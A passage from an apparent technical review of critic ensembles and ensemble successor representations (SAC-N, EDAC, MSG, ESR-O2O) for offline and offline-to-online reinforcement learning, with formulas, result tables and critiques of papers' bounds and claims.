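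An, Moon and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, using ten critics trained on D4RL's medium data for the half-cheetah. In the recorded states, the critics' values had a larger standard deviation for random actions than for the behaviour policy's actions.

A critic predicts the total reward that follows an action, so gaps in the data further along the route also affect its predictions. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) demonstrate this in *Why So Pessimistic?* using a line from −1 to 1, with a reward near the right end and a policy that always moves right by 0.1. They deleted all data between −0.33 and 0.33, then trained 64 critics separately. The critics gave similar values to the right of the gap but widely different values to the left, despite plentiful data there, because an agent that starts on the left has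 to cross the gap to reach the reward.

### From spread to penalty

One way to turn the spread into caution is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean value. Another is to use the lowest value. If the N values are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the two are closely related:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min]\approx\mu-c(N)\,\sigma,\qquad c(N)=\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)$$

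Here π is the number 3.14…, and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the point on a standard Gaussian below which a given share of draws falls. The table shows the exact values for μ = 10 and σ = 2. The approximation gives 8.8 for two critics and is more accurate for larger ensembles.

| Critics | c(N) | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.9 |

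A recorded action in the same state might have a mean value of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The minimum of ten critics is about 9.2 for this action and 6.9 for the uncertain one, so the agent chooses the recorded action even though its mean is lower. If the critics agreed about an unrecorded action with a mean of 10, the agent could still choose it.

The formula assumes independent errors. If the errors of any two critics have a correlation of 0.75, the penalty is half as large. If all the critics make the same error, the minimum equals the mean and there is no penalty, so the ensemble is overconfident.

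### Many critics, or fewer that differ more

An and colleagues tested how far the minimum alone could go. Their method, SAC-N, extends soft actor-critic from two critics to N. Apart from soft actor-critic's bonus for random behaviour, every critic trains towards the same target:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_j(s',a')$$

The action a′ comes from the policy the agent is learning, which is trained to favour actions with a high minimum value. The method needs no model of the behaviour policy and no separate penalty on unrecorded actions.

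The table compares SAC-N with other methods on D4RL's hopper, half-cheetah and walker, with six datasets for each robot. EDAC is the researchers' second method. All scores are for the task the data came from.

| Method | Critics | Hopper, medium | Average of 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 0.8 | 16.2 |
| CQL | 2 | 61.9 | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 10 to 500 | 100.3 | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 10 to 50 | 101.6 | 85.2 |

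SAC-N and EDAC also chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did. Adding critics to CQL did not have the same benefit. On the hopper's medium data, CQL's score fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with a hundred, probably because taking the minimum over more critics made an already pessimistic method more so.

SAC-N used 10 critics in the half-cheetah runs, 20 in most of the walker runs, and 200 to 500 in the hopper runs. On the replay datasets, five or fewer critics were enough to reach similar scores, probably because more varied data leave fewer unfamiliar actions for the minimum to penalise.

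An and colleagues traced the need for hundreds of critics to the critics' slopes, meaning how each critic's value changes as the action changes. Suppose an action has two components, such as the forces on two joints, and two critics assign the same value to a recorded action. Their slopes there are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). If the policy increases the second force by one unit, one critic's value rises by 0.6 and the other's falls by 0.6, so the minimum falls. If it increases the first force by one unit instead, both values rise by 0.8 and remain equal, so taking the minimum does not penalize the new action, even though that action is missing from the data.

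EDAC, short for ensemble-diversified actor-critic, adds a term to the critics' loss that makes their slopes point in different directions:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos\left(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two slopes point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, and η sets the strength of the term. In the two-force example, the slopes of three critics could each have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. Moving the policy in any direction would then lower at least one critic's value by 0.5 or more per unit. With this term, EDAC needed 50 critics for the hopper and 10 for the other robots.

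The term does not change the values of recorded actions. When the researchers tried to increase the spread of those values directly, the values either grew without limit or became far too low. On the walker's expert data, unscaled returns with this approach were between 20 and 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC.

Diverse slopes also helped on a very small dataset, 5,000 transitions from human demonstrations of turning a pen. EDAC scored 52.1, compared with 9.5 for SAC-N and 25.8 for behavioural cloning. But EDAC scored between 0.1 and 10.7 on the other three tasks with human demonstrations, so diverse slopes did not generally make up for such limited data.

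### How shared targets can produce optimism

In SAC-N, all critics train towards one pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that such a shared target can raise values instead of lowering them. A penalty on one state-action pair lowers the targets of the transitions that lead to it, and the networks generalise from these targets to other pairs. This often lowers the values of similar pairs, but it can also raise the values of some pairs.

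Suppose the critics' predictions have a standard deviation of 1 at state-action pair X and 3 at pair Y, and the penalty is one standard deviation. With γ = 0.9, the penalty at Y lowers the target for a transition leading to Y by 2.7. If lowering that target by 1 raises the prediction at X by 0.5, the prediction at X rises by 1.35. After the penalty of 1 at X is subtracted, the value at X is still 0.35 higher than it would have been without any pessimism.

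For very wide networks, the paper derives the penalties that result from shared and independent targets:

$$\text{shared: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}\qquad\qquad\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(Bu)^2]}$$

Here u is the part of each critic's random starting values that the data do not correct, and the matrix B describes how errors propagate through bootstrapping and generalisation. With a shared target, the method takes the standard deviation across critics first and then multiplies it by B. Because B can contain negative numbers, the result can be a bonus instead of a penalty. With independent targets, each critic propagates its own errors and the method takes the standard deviation at the end, so the result can't be negative and is never a bonus. In the example, if the errors at X and Y are independent, the penalty at X is √(1² + 1.35²), or about 1.7.

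To check that the problem does not depend on very wide networks, the researchers simulated 1,000 small random datasets with linear value functions. In 221 runs, at least one pair received a bonus. The derivation and the simulation both use the mean minus the standard deviation, so they do not exactly cover SAC-N's minimum. Shared targets do not always fail. On the line with the gap, both kinds approximated the cautious values of independent critics well.

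Their own method, MSG (model standard-deviation gradients), trains each critic towards a target that uses only that critic's estimate of the next value. It adds pessimism when the policy chooses actions, by scoring each action as the critics' mean estimate minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. By the formula above, subtracting 4 standard deviations by taking a minimum would require about 19,000 critics. SAC-N can use a smaller penalty because it subtracts one in every target, and bootstrapping adds up these penalties over future steps.

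Adding critics increases the penalty in SAC-N, but in MSG it only makes the estimates of the mean and standard deviation more accurate.

Experiments on D4RL's locomotion tasks are consistent with this difference. With 4 critics, a shared minimum performed as well as MSG. With 64, the shared minimum performed worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance hardly changed. An and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the number of critics for each robot.

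The difference was larger in the ant mazes, where the agent has to combine pieces of many recorded routes. The versions with shared targets failed completely with either 4 or 64 critics, although their code differed from MSG's in only two lines. The table compares MSG's scores with IQL's published results.

| Maze dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
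| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

On narrow data, such as recordings of a single expert, MSG sometimes needed a CQL-style penalty on unrecorded actions in addition to its ensemble. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that this is because critics can't make accurate predictions about poor actions if the data contain none. The ensemble is therefore least reliable on narrow data, where caution is most needed.

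### Ensembles during fine-tuning

Once the agent can act again, it can correct an overestimate by trying the action, but a badly overestimated action can ruin the policy first. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) tested how much the initial critic matters. They trained a half-cheetah policy with CQL and paired it with either CQL's pessimistic critic or a new critic trained to evaluate the same policy without pessimism. They then continued training both versions with ordinary soft actor-critic.

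After training on random data, which contain a wide range of actions, the two versions performed about equally well. After training on the narrower medium-expert data, the agent with the non-pessimistic critic lost its initial skill, and its average return fell to zero at one point. The pessimistic critic prevented this. Nakamoto and colleagues found that performance can also drop early because values are too low rather than too high, so a critic for fine-tuning needs to give cautious estimates for unfamiliar actions without undervaluing the existing policy.

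Lee and colleagues therefore train five CQL agents separately and average their critics and policies. The method's pessimism comes from CQL, not from taking the minimum over critics as SAC-N does. Averaging reduces the effect of a single critic that overvalues a bad action. If four critics give an action a value of 2 and the fifth gives it 12, the average is 4. On the walker's medium-expert data, the averaged critic was better than a single critic at valuing random actions below the agent's own.

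The method also changes which transitions the agent replays. When the half-cheetah agent trained only on new experience, its return dropped from about 4,500 to below 3,000. When it drew evenly from old and new data, it was stable at first but improved slowly, because the large offline dataset dominated. Balanced replay trains a network to estimate how common each state-action pair is in the online data relative to the offline data:

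$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)}$$

The agent samples each stored transition with probability proportional to w, so it trains more often on transitions that resemble its current behaviour. On the walker task, the agent soon stopped using the old transitions from the random dataset, while those from the medium-expert dataset remained useful throughout.

In a comparison of one, two and five members, larger ensembles improved fine-tuning on the walker's random data. But without balanced replay, even five members improved slowly or unstably, so the ensemble accounts for only part of the improvement. If the reward changed, balanced replay would need relabelled transitions, because w depends only on states and actions, and a transition could look highly relevant while still carrying the old task's reward.

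*ENOTO* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2023) uses the minimum of the critics' estimates during offline training and relaxes it once the agent starts acting. It increases the number of critics in CQL to ten, then removes CQL's penalty at the start of fine-tuning. On the nine locomotion datasets as a whole, taking the minimum over ten critics was enough to prevent the early drop in performance that occurred with two, but the agent improved slowly.

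To speed it up, the researchers compared five ways of combining the critics in the target. The plain average and a randomly weighted average were unstable on the hopper and the walker. Taking the minimum of each pair of critics and averaging over all 45 pairs worked best. For the earlier values of μ = 10 and σ = 2, this raises the expected target from 6.9 to 8.9, compared with 10 for the plain average. The pairwise rule still penalizes disagreement, but the penalty does not grow with the size of the ensemble.

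The full version of ENOTO also includes SUNRISE, an existing technique that uses the critics' disagreement to reweight the targets and encourage exploration. On most of the locomotion datasets, ENOTO learned faster than six other methods for offline-to-online or ordinary online learning, though Zhao and colleagues had to use public reimplementations of some of them. Keeping the offline data slowed ENOTO down, which agrees with WSRL's results without offline data. In the ant mazes, they added the ensemble to a different offline method, LAPO. The ensemble helped in the large mazes but made little difference in the small and medium ones, where LAPO with two critics was already close to the maximum score.

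### The cost of large ensembles

The critics in these experiments are small and can run in parallel, which keeps training time manageable even with 50 or 500 of them. An and colleagues measured the time for 1,000 updates on the hopper's medium data. SAC-N with 500 critics took 44 seconds and 5.1 GB of memory, compared with 38 seconds and 1.4 GB for CQL. EDAC took 31 seconds and 1.8 GB. With larger networks, the extra computation would be harder to avoid. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests, MSG with 64 separate critics ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single critic.

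One way to save memory is to share most of the weights. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, store one weight matrix W per layer and two short vectors for each member. The weights of member k are

$$W_k=W\circ(v_k s_k^{\top})$$

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. Ten separate copies need 655,360, while ten rank-one members need only 70,656. On the hopper's medium data, the method trained in a little over half of CQL's time.

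The rank-one network averaged 83.6 over 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 71.2 for EDAC with ten critics. But An and colleagues used 50 critics for the hopper, and their published EDAC scores average 82.9 over the same datasets. The rank-one network thus roughly matches EDAC with fewer resources.

The method uses a shared minimum and is very sensitive to the number of ensemble members. The table shows its scores on the walker's medium-expert data.

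| Members | Score | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 × 10¹² |

Going from 10 to 20 independent members increases c(N) only from 1.54 to 1.87, so the collapse must come from repeated bootstrapping magnifying the penalty. An engineer who can't test the policy in the environment would struggle to find the right number of members.

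The rank-one results also cover only locomotion. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried rank-one members and two other ways of sharing weights in MSG. All three were competitive on locomotion but failed in the ant mazes for most settings. Sharing weights may make the critics' errors too similar on harder problems, though those experiments did not isolate the cause.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) builds on IQL, which never needs values for unrecorded actions, and trains several small value networks with shared weights. The more these networks disagree about a state, the less weight UNIQ gives to underestimates there, which makes IQL's expectile regression less optimistic. To judge whether a disagreement is large, UNIQ divides the standard deviation of their estimates by a typical Bellman error on held-out transitions.

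UNIQ used about 250 MB of memory and raised IQL's average over nine locomotion datasets from 81.6 to 85.2. In the same comparison, EDAC averaged 92.9 and SAC-N 83.5. UNIQ's lead over SAC-N is doubtful, because SAC-N's average includes a score of 40.8 on the hopper's medium data, where An and colleagues reported 100.3.

UNIQ's own results on the hopper's medium-replay data also have a problem. The main score is 101.6, an average over three seeds, but one of those seeds scored 59.3 in a separate test. The other two would have to average about 123 to produce that average, higher than any score in the paper, so the two figures probably come from different checkpoints or settings.

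Large ensembles may not be necessary for these benchmarks. ReBRAC, a 2023 refinement of TD3+BC, trains two critics, the usual number in online methods, and penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones. Upadhyay counts it among the heavier methods, but its average of 89.7 is only about three points below EDAC's. A well-tuned penalty therefore seems to provide much of the ensemble's benefit on locomotion data. The case for many separate critics is stronger on the ant mazes.

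### Caution about one task

None of these experiments changes the reward between offline training and the test. The ant mazes come closest to transfer, because the recorded ants often ran to places other than the test goal, but the rewards in the data are already based on that goal. The ensembles protect the agent from actions with overestimated values on a single task.

When the reward in the five-cell corridor moves to cell 1, critics trained on the expert's log still agree on the old value of stepping right. Their agreement reflects the amount of data on the old reward, so it doesn't show that the value is out of date.

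Relabelling the log makes the ensemble's caution harmful. All the critics then value stepping right at 0. Suppose their values for stepping left, which is missing from the log, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The minimum of ten critics is about −0.3, so the agent keeps walking right, away from the reward. An agent that instead added one standard deviation to the mean, as some online methods do to encourage exploration, would value the step left at 0.2 and try it.

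## An ensemble of successor representations for new rewards

An ensemble of critics can make an agent cautious about actions missing from its data, but every critic still learns the old reward. Wang and colleagues extend the ensemble to the successor representation. Their method, ESR-O2O (ensemble successor representations for offline-to-online learning), trains several representations on data from one task and puts a separate critic on top of each. When the reward changes, the agent keeps the representations and retrains the critics. Wang and colleagues expect several different representations of a narrow dataset to transfer better than one.

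### One critic per representation

ESR-O2O has n representation networks, ψ₁ to ψₙ, which start from different random weights. For a state s and an action a, each network predicts the discounted sum of future features. After a recorded step from s to s′, network k moves part of the way towards a target that contains its own prediction for the next state:

$$\psi_k(s,a)\leftarrow\psi_k(s,a)+\alpha\left[\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\psi_k(s',a')-\psi_k(s,a)\right]$$

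The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and a′ is the action that the current policy chooses in s′. Wang and colleagues assume that the features φ are available. If the state is already a list of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, φ can be the state itself. If such a robot always moves at a speed of 2 and γ = 0.9, the entry for speed in ψ is then 20.

Each critic takes the output of its own representation as input and predicts the return for the current task:

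$$Q_k(\psi_k(s,a))\leftarrow Q_k(\psi_k(s,a))+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q_k(\psi_k(s',a'))-Q_k(\psi_k(s,a))\right]$$

Both rules use independent targets, which avoid the unintended optimism that shared targets can cause. The members affect one another only through the policy, which prefers the action with the highest minimum value:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\min_k Q_k(\psi_k(s,a))$$

Suppose a log from the fork contains only turns to A, where the agent earns 1 per step. Two networks learn that this turn leads to nine discounted visits to A. The log has no turns to B, so their predictions for that turn depend on their starting weights. One might predict two discounted visits to A and the other five. Critics that multiply visits by rewards then value the turn to A at 9 and the turn to B at 2 and 5. The agent uses the minimum, 2, for the turn to B, so it keeps turning to A.

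Wang and colleagues argue that an ensemble measures uncertainty, reduces bias in the estimates and makes learning more efficient, and that its varied estimates make up for limited coverage. The last claim needs the most evidence, because different starting weights do not add transitions to the log.

### The two training stages

Offline training repeats these steps on data from the old task:

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the dataset.
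2. Update every representation with the first rule.
3. Update every critic with the second rule, using the old rewards.
4. Move the target copies of the networks a little closer to the current networks.
5. Update the policy towards the actions with the highest minimum value.

Online fine-tuning uses the new reward:

1. Load the policy, critics, representations and target copies, and freeze the representations.
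2. Act in the environment and store each transition with its new reward.
3. Update the critics and the policy with the same rules as before.
4. Update the target copies, then return to step 2 until the agent has used its limited number of online steps.

Freezing the representations prevents early online experience from damaging them. Wang and colleagues leave the alternative, fine-tuning them on new data, for future work.

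The agent keeps its critics and policy from the old task, so it starts with values for the old reward, as IQL did in the four-room grid. ESR-O2O also continues to use the minimum of the critics' estimates during online training, which discourages actions for which the estimates differ, even if those actions are necessary for the new task. The algorithm has no exploration bonus, so the agent discovers such actions mainly through randomness in its policy.

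### What a nonlinear critic gains and loses

With ordinary successor features $\psi$, the value is $\psi^{\top}w$, and replacing the reward weights $w$ immediately re-evaluates the old policy. An ESR-O2O critic is a network with several layers, so it has no such weights to replace. After a reward change, it must learn new values by temporal-difference learning, like an ordinary critic. ESR-O2O therefore loses the main speed advantage of successor features. The critic does inherit a description of each state-action pair in terms of what used to follow it.

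In return, the critic can work around a representation that predicts visits under the wrong policy. At the fork, the representation of a policy that always turns to A gives $s_0$ the features (1, 0.9, 8.1, 0). If the reward moves to B, the new reward weights give $s_0$ a value of 0. Once the agent has tried turning to B, a nonlinear critic can learn to assign 8.1 to the same features, because it can use them as a label for the state instead of treating the third entry as visits to a rewarded place.

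However, the critic can only use information that the representation preserves, and summing raw observations can hide important differences. Suppose a robot arm earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at position 0. One arm rests there, while another alternates between positions 1 and −1 at each step, starting at 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of positions is 0 for the resting arm and 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, for the moving arm. The critic must therefore predict a return of 10 from an input of 0 and a return of 0 from an input of 0.53. These inputs are close together, given that an arm resting at position 1 has a sum of 10. Other features, such as speed, may make the two cases easier to distinguish.

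### The performance bound

The bound that Wang and colleagues give on the error in the fine-tuned values assumes that values are linear. Let $\psi^*$ be the successor features of the best new policy and $w$ the true reward weights, so that $Q^*=\psi^{*\top}w$. The agent has $\hat\psi$ from offline training and learns $\hat w$ online, so its estimate is $\hat Q=\hat\psi^{\top}\hat w$. Adding and subtracting $\hat\psi^{\top}w$ splits the error into two parts:

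$$Q^*-\hat Q=(\psi^*-\hat\psi)^{\top}w+\hat\psi^{\top}(w-\hat w)$$

The size of a dot product is at most the largest absolute entry of one vector times the sum of the absolute entries of the other. Hence

$$|Q^*-\hat Q|\le\lVert w\rVert_\infty\lVert\psi^*-\hat\psi\rVert_1+\lVert\hat\psi\rVert_\infty\lVert w-\hat w\rVert_1$$

This inequality holds at the fork. If $\hat\psi$ belongs to the policy that always turns to A and the reward moves to B, then even with exact reward weights, the error at $s_0$ is 8.1 and the bound is 16.2.

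The problem comes in the next step, a lemma that bounds the distance between the successor features by the error in the estimated dynamics:

$$\lVert\psi^*-\hat\psi\rVert_1\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\lVert P^*-P\rVert_1$$

Wang and colleagues define $P^*$ and $P$ as the true and estimated dynamics. The result fails if $P$ describes only the environment, as the fork example showed. With exact dynamics, the right side is 0 but the left side is 16.2.

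For this step, Wang and colleagues cite a theorem from *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021). The theorem concerns a single process whose transition probabilities already include a fixed policy, and it does not compare the old policy with the best new one.

A valid version uses $P^{\pi}$, the transitions that each policy produces. As Bendib and colleagues write it, the Bellman equation for successor features is $\psi^{\pi}=\phi+\gamma P^{\pi}\psi^{\pi}$. Subtracting the equation for π from the one for another policy π′ and rearranging gives

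$$\psi^{\pi'}-\psi^{\pi}=\gamma\,(I-\gamma P^{\pi'})^{-1}(P^{\pi'}-P^{\pi})\,\psi^{\pi}$$

The inverse can magnify the difference by at most 1/(1 − γ), and $\psi^{\pi}$ contributes at most another 1/(1 − γ). The factor is again γ/(1 − γ)², but it now multiplies the difference between the two policies' transitions. At the fork, one policy always moves from $s_1$ to A and the other always moves to B, so the tables' rows for $s_1$ differ by 2. With γ = 0.9, the corrected bound is 90 × 2 = 180, which is valid but far above the true value of 16.2.

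The other part of the lemma covers the error in the reward weights:

$$\lVert w-\hat w\rVert_1\le\sqrt d\left(\sqrt\lambda+r_{\max}\sqrt{2\log\tfrac1\delta+d\log\left(1+\tfrac{N}{\lambda d}\right)}\right)$$

Here d is the number of features, N is the number of transitions collected online, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, λ is a constant that stabilises the regression, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The right side grows with N, even though more data should make the estimated weights more accurate. For d = 10, λ = 1, $r_{\max}$ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right side rises from 26 with 1,000 transitions to 36 with 250,000.

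The regression result behind this inequality is stronger because it measures the error relative to the amount of data in each direction of the feature space, which the lemma leaves out. How much the extra data help therefore depends on coverage for the reward weights too. If every feature vector has length 1 and the online data cover all directions evenly, one can divide the bound by √(1 + N/d), which lowers the figures to about 2.6 and 0.23.

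Even with these corrections, the bound would not explain why ESR-O2O works. It applies to linear values, which the method replaces with nonlinear critics, and it does not depend on the number of ensemble members. Wang and colleagues argue separately that an ensemble reduces bias and so narrows the gaps in the bound, but they do not derive this reduction. The evidence for the ensemble therefore comes from the experiments.

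### The task pairs

Wang and colleagues randomly chose pairs of tasks with the same robot and physics but different rewards. Their agents trained for a million steps on data from the first task and then for 250,000 steps online on the second, with five random seeds per task.

| Environment | Offline task | Online task | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped | Walk | Roll | Small |
| Walker | Run | Jump | Small |
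| Walker | Walk | Flip | Small |
| Robot arm | Top left | Bottom left | Large |
| Robot arm | Top right | Bottom right | Large |
| Robot arm | Bottom right | Bottom left | Large |
| Meta-World drawer | Close | Open | Large |
| Meta-World window | Open | Close | Large |
| AntMaze, three sizes | Reach a goal | Reach the same goal | None |

The walker's jumping task may be a misprint, because elsewhere the paper lists jumping only for the quadruped. The paper has no numerical measure of the gaps, so the size of each one is a judgement about how useful the old behaviour will be.

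The data for the quadruped, walker and robot arm are of the same four types that Wang and colleagues used in the rolling-to-walking test. The data for Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, come from a scripted controller.

The main comparisons are with methods for fine-tuning on the original task. PEX keeps the offline policy unchanged, adds a new one and lets the agent choose between their actions. PROTO limits how far the policy can move in each update. The others are AWAC and an ensemble of CQL agents from Lee and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues call Off2On.

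### Large reward gaps

On the robot arm, the other methods mostly failed to learn a useful policy for the new corner, while ESR-O2O improved with all four types of data. Its results with medium-replay data were close to those with replay data, so it did not need recordings of an expert. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

For Meta-World, it reports average returns. The offline figures are for the old task and the final figures are for the new one.

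| Method | Drawer, offline | Drawer, final | Window, offline | Window, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEX | 3,409 ± 1,703 | 812 ± 789 | 394 ± 255 | 572 ± 369 |
| PROTO | 3,646 ± 885 | 396 ± 30 | 977 ± 870 | 175 ± 165 |
| ESR-O2O | 3,250 ± 1,875 | 2,278 ± 275 | 281 ± 16 | 2,910 ± 1,446 |

ESR-O2O had the lowest offline return on both tasks but by far the highest final return. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five seeds, its final lead over PEX is 3.9 standard errors on the drawer task and 3.5 on the window task, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the result. Its performance on the window task still varied widely.

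It is also unclear what transferred in the window tasks. ESR-O2O's return of 281 for opening the window suggests that its old policy was poor, yet the agent later learned to close it. The frozen representations may have helped, or ESR-O2O may simply be good at learning online.

### Small reward gaps

More of the old behaviour was useful when the quadruped switched from walking to rolling and when the walker switched tasks. PEX and AWAC adapted to some extent, while Off2On was unstable. Off2On has an ensemble of critics, so an ensemble alone is evidently not enough to handle a change of reward. However, its critics also use CQL's penalty, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of adding successor representations.

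ESR-O2O did better than these methods. It did better than IQL with medium, medium-replay and replay data, and about as well with expert data.

Expert data also hindered adaptation when the reward gap was large. After training on expert data, ESR-O2O did well on the old task but adapted less well to the new one than it did after training on the other datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may have limited ability to produce varied representations from very narrow data.

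Another possible reason, which their experiments do not test, is that the critic receives similar inputs for actions that the new task may need to distinguish. With γ = 0.99, the current step accounts for only about 1% of the total weight in ψ. If an expert policy quickly returns to the same gait after almost any first action, the rest of the prediction is nearly the same for every action.

### No reward gap

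AntMaze, which has two datasets for each maze size, tests whether the method also works when the task stays the same. The researchers took the other methods' scores from a public reimplementation. They also added an imitation term to ESR-O2O's policy training because many competing methods have one.

| Method | Offline average | Final average | Large maze, diverse data, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 18.1 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
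| CQL | 48.4 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| IQL | 56.3 | 78.5 | 64.3 |
| Cal-QL | 53.0 | 97.3 | 91.5 |
| ESR-O2O | 78.7 | 98.2 | 97.8 |

Wang and colleagues say ESR-O2O outperformed all the other methods by a significant margin, which is true of the offline scores but not of the final ones. Its final average was less than a point above Cal-QL's, and that lead comes entirely from the large maze with diverse data. On the other five datasets, Cal-QL averaged 98.5 and ESR-O2O 98.3.

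Successor representations may not be responsible for the offline advantage either. Ghasemipour and colleagues' MSG uses 64 ordinary critics. It averaged 72.0 on the two large-maze datasets and 89.1 on the two medium ones, while ESR-O2O averaged 72.5 and 67.7. The papers' set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that independent critics can produce similar results in these mazes without a successor representation.

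### Removing parts of the ensemble

To find out which parts matter, Wang and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. One replaced the ensemble of representations with a single representation but kept the ensemble of critics, and the other had neither ensemble.

On the robot arm, the agent learned no useful policy without the ensemble of representations, and the loss was larger with narrow data. On the quadruped, where the old and new rewards differ less, removing only the ensemble of representations caused a relatively small drop, but removing the ensemble of critics as well caused a large one. Several critics therefore seem to be enough when much of the old behaviour is still useful, but a harder change of task also requires several representations.

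A second test varied the number of ensemble members from 2 to 10, using three seeds. Performance was strong with six or more members and became more stable as the number increased. With four members, performance fell substantially on some tasks, and with two, the agent struggled to learn during fine-tuning. The members train in parallel, but the paper reports no training times.

Adding members may help because different members preserve different information about the states, so that at least some critics can learn the new values easily. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the representations differ, so their results cannot confirm this. Greater caution alone is unlikely to explain the benefit, since caution can make it harder to discover what a new task needs.

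### Variety or capacity

The ablations also do not control for model size. An agent with ten representations has about ten times as many weights in that part of the model as an agent with one, so it might do better because its members vary or because it can store more information.

Testing a single, wider network would distinguish between the two explanations. If it adapted as well as ten separate networks, the benefit would come from capacity. For example, a network with two hidden layers of about 810 units has roughly as many weights between those layers as ten networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. The paper reports no such control.

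Another useful control would start ten networks from identical weights, keeping the full method's parameter count but giving little variety. A third would give all ten representations to a single critic, to test whether taking the minimum over critics matters. The published ablations also include no such version, so they cannot show how much the critic ensemble adds once there are several representations.

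### Training time and missing baselines

According to the appendix, ESR-O2O trained offline for a million steps, while Off2On, PEX and PROTO trained for only 500,000. All four then trained online for 250,000 steps. The longer offline training may have given ESR-O2O better representations, but it could also have put it at a disadvantage, since Huang and colleagues found that IQL agents with longer offline training improved less online. The appendix also reports that IQL, CQL and TD3+BC trained offline for the full million steps, so the comparison with them is fairer. These three methods also failed on the robot arm, so unequal training time cannot explain all of ESR-O2O's advantage.

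A more serious gap is that there is no comparison with an agent that learns the new task from scratch, so it is unclear whether offline training sped up the learning of tasks such as closing the window. Wang and colleagues built ESR-O2O on the code of RLPD, which can be a strong competitor without any pre-training. In *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Park and Levine (2024) found that RLPD reached scores of 94 and 81 on the two large AntMaze datasets after a million online steps.

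The paper also does not compare ESR-O2O with zero-shot methods, which could produce a policy for the new reward before any online steps. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) reports improved forward-backward models that matched single-task offline agents in several locomotion environments. How well such models would perform on Wang and colleagues' narrow datasets is an open question.

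### Related methods and later tests

No independent replication of ESR-O2O seems to exist. Wang and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal in July 2024, and a university's record of their paper shows two citations. Later studies have tested some of the method's ideas in other settings.

*Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026) also separates dynamics from rewards in offline training and uses uncertainty to correct errors on unfamiliar actions. But in meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can quickly identify a new one, so good results there would not show that data from a single task are enough.

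Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, also freeze successor features, but they use those of zero-shot models. Online, the agent searches for a better task vector z than the one it inferred from the reward. This search adjusts only hundreds of numbers, rather than the millions of weights in a full policy network.

One of their methods, ReLA, preserves the ability to change the reward weights immediately. If the features cannot fully express the new reward r, it splits the value into two parts:

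$$Q_r^{\pi_z}=\psi(s,a,z)^{\top}z_r+Q^{\pi_z}_{r-\phi^{\top}z_r}$$

Here $z_r$ contains the weights that best fit the new reward. The frozen successor features provide part of the value, and a small new critic learns the rest. Suppose the features at the fork do not distinguish A from B, and only B earns a reward of 1. If A and B are visited equally often in the data, the best weight is 0.5. For a policy that always turns to B, the frozen features then give $s_0$ a value of 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.05. The new critic has to learn only the remaining 4.05, whereas each critic in ESR-O2O has to relearn the full 8.1.

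Another method, LoLA, avoids training a critic. It runs the agent for a fixed number of steps, adds up the actual rewards and uses the frozen features to estimate the rest of the return. This prevented a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning, but LoLA must reset the environment to states the agent has already visited, which is easy in a simulator but usually impractical on a physical robot.

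Across four kinds of pre-trained model, these methods improved zero-shot performance by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes and beat agents that fine-tuned the whole policy with a new critic. The tests used five seeds and included the walker and quadruped, so frozen successor features can support fast adaptation in the same types of environment as in the ESR-O2O experiments. But the models for those robots were trained on broad exploration data, and Sikchi and colleagues warn that poor coverage of the states where a new task gives rewards can lead to a bad starting policy.

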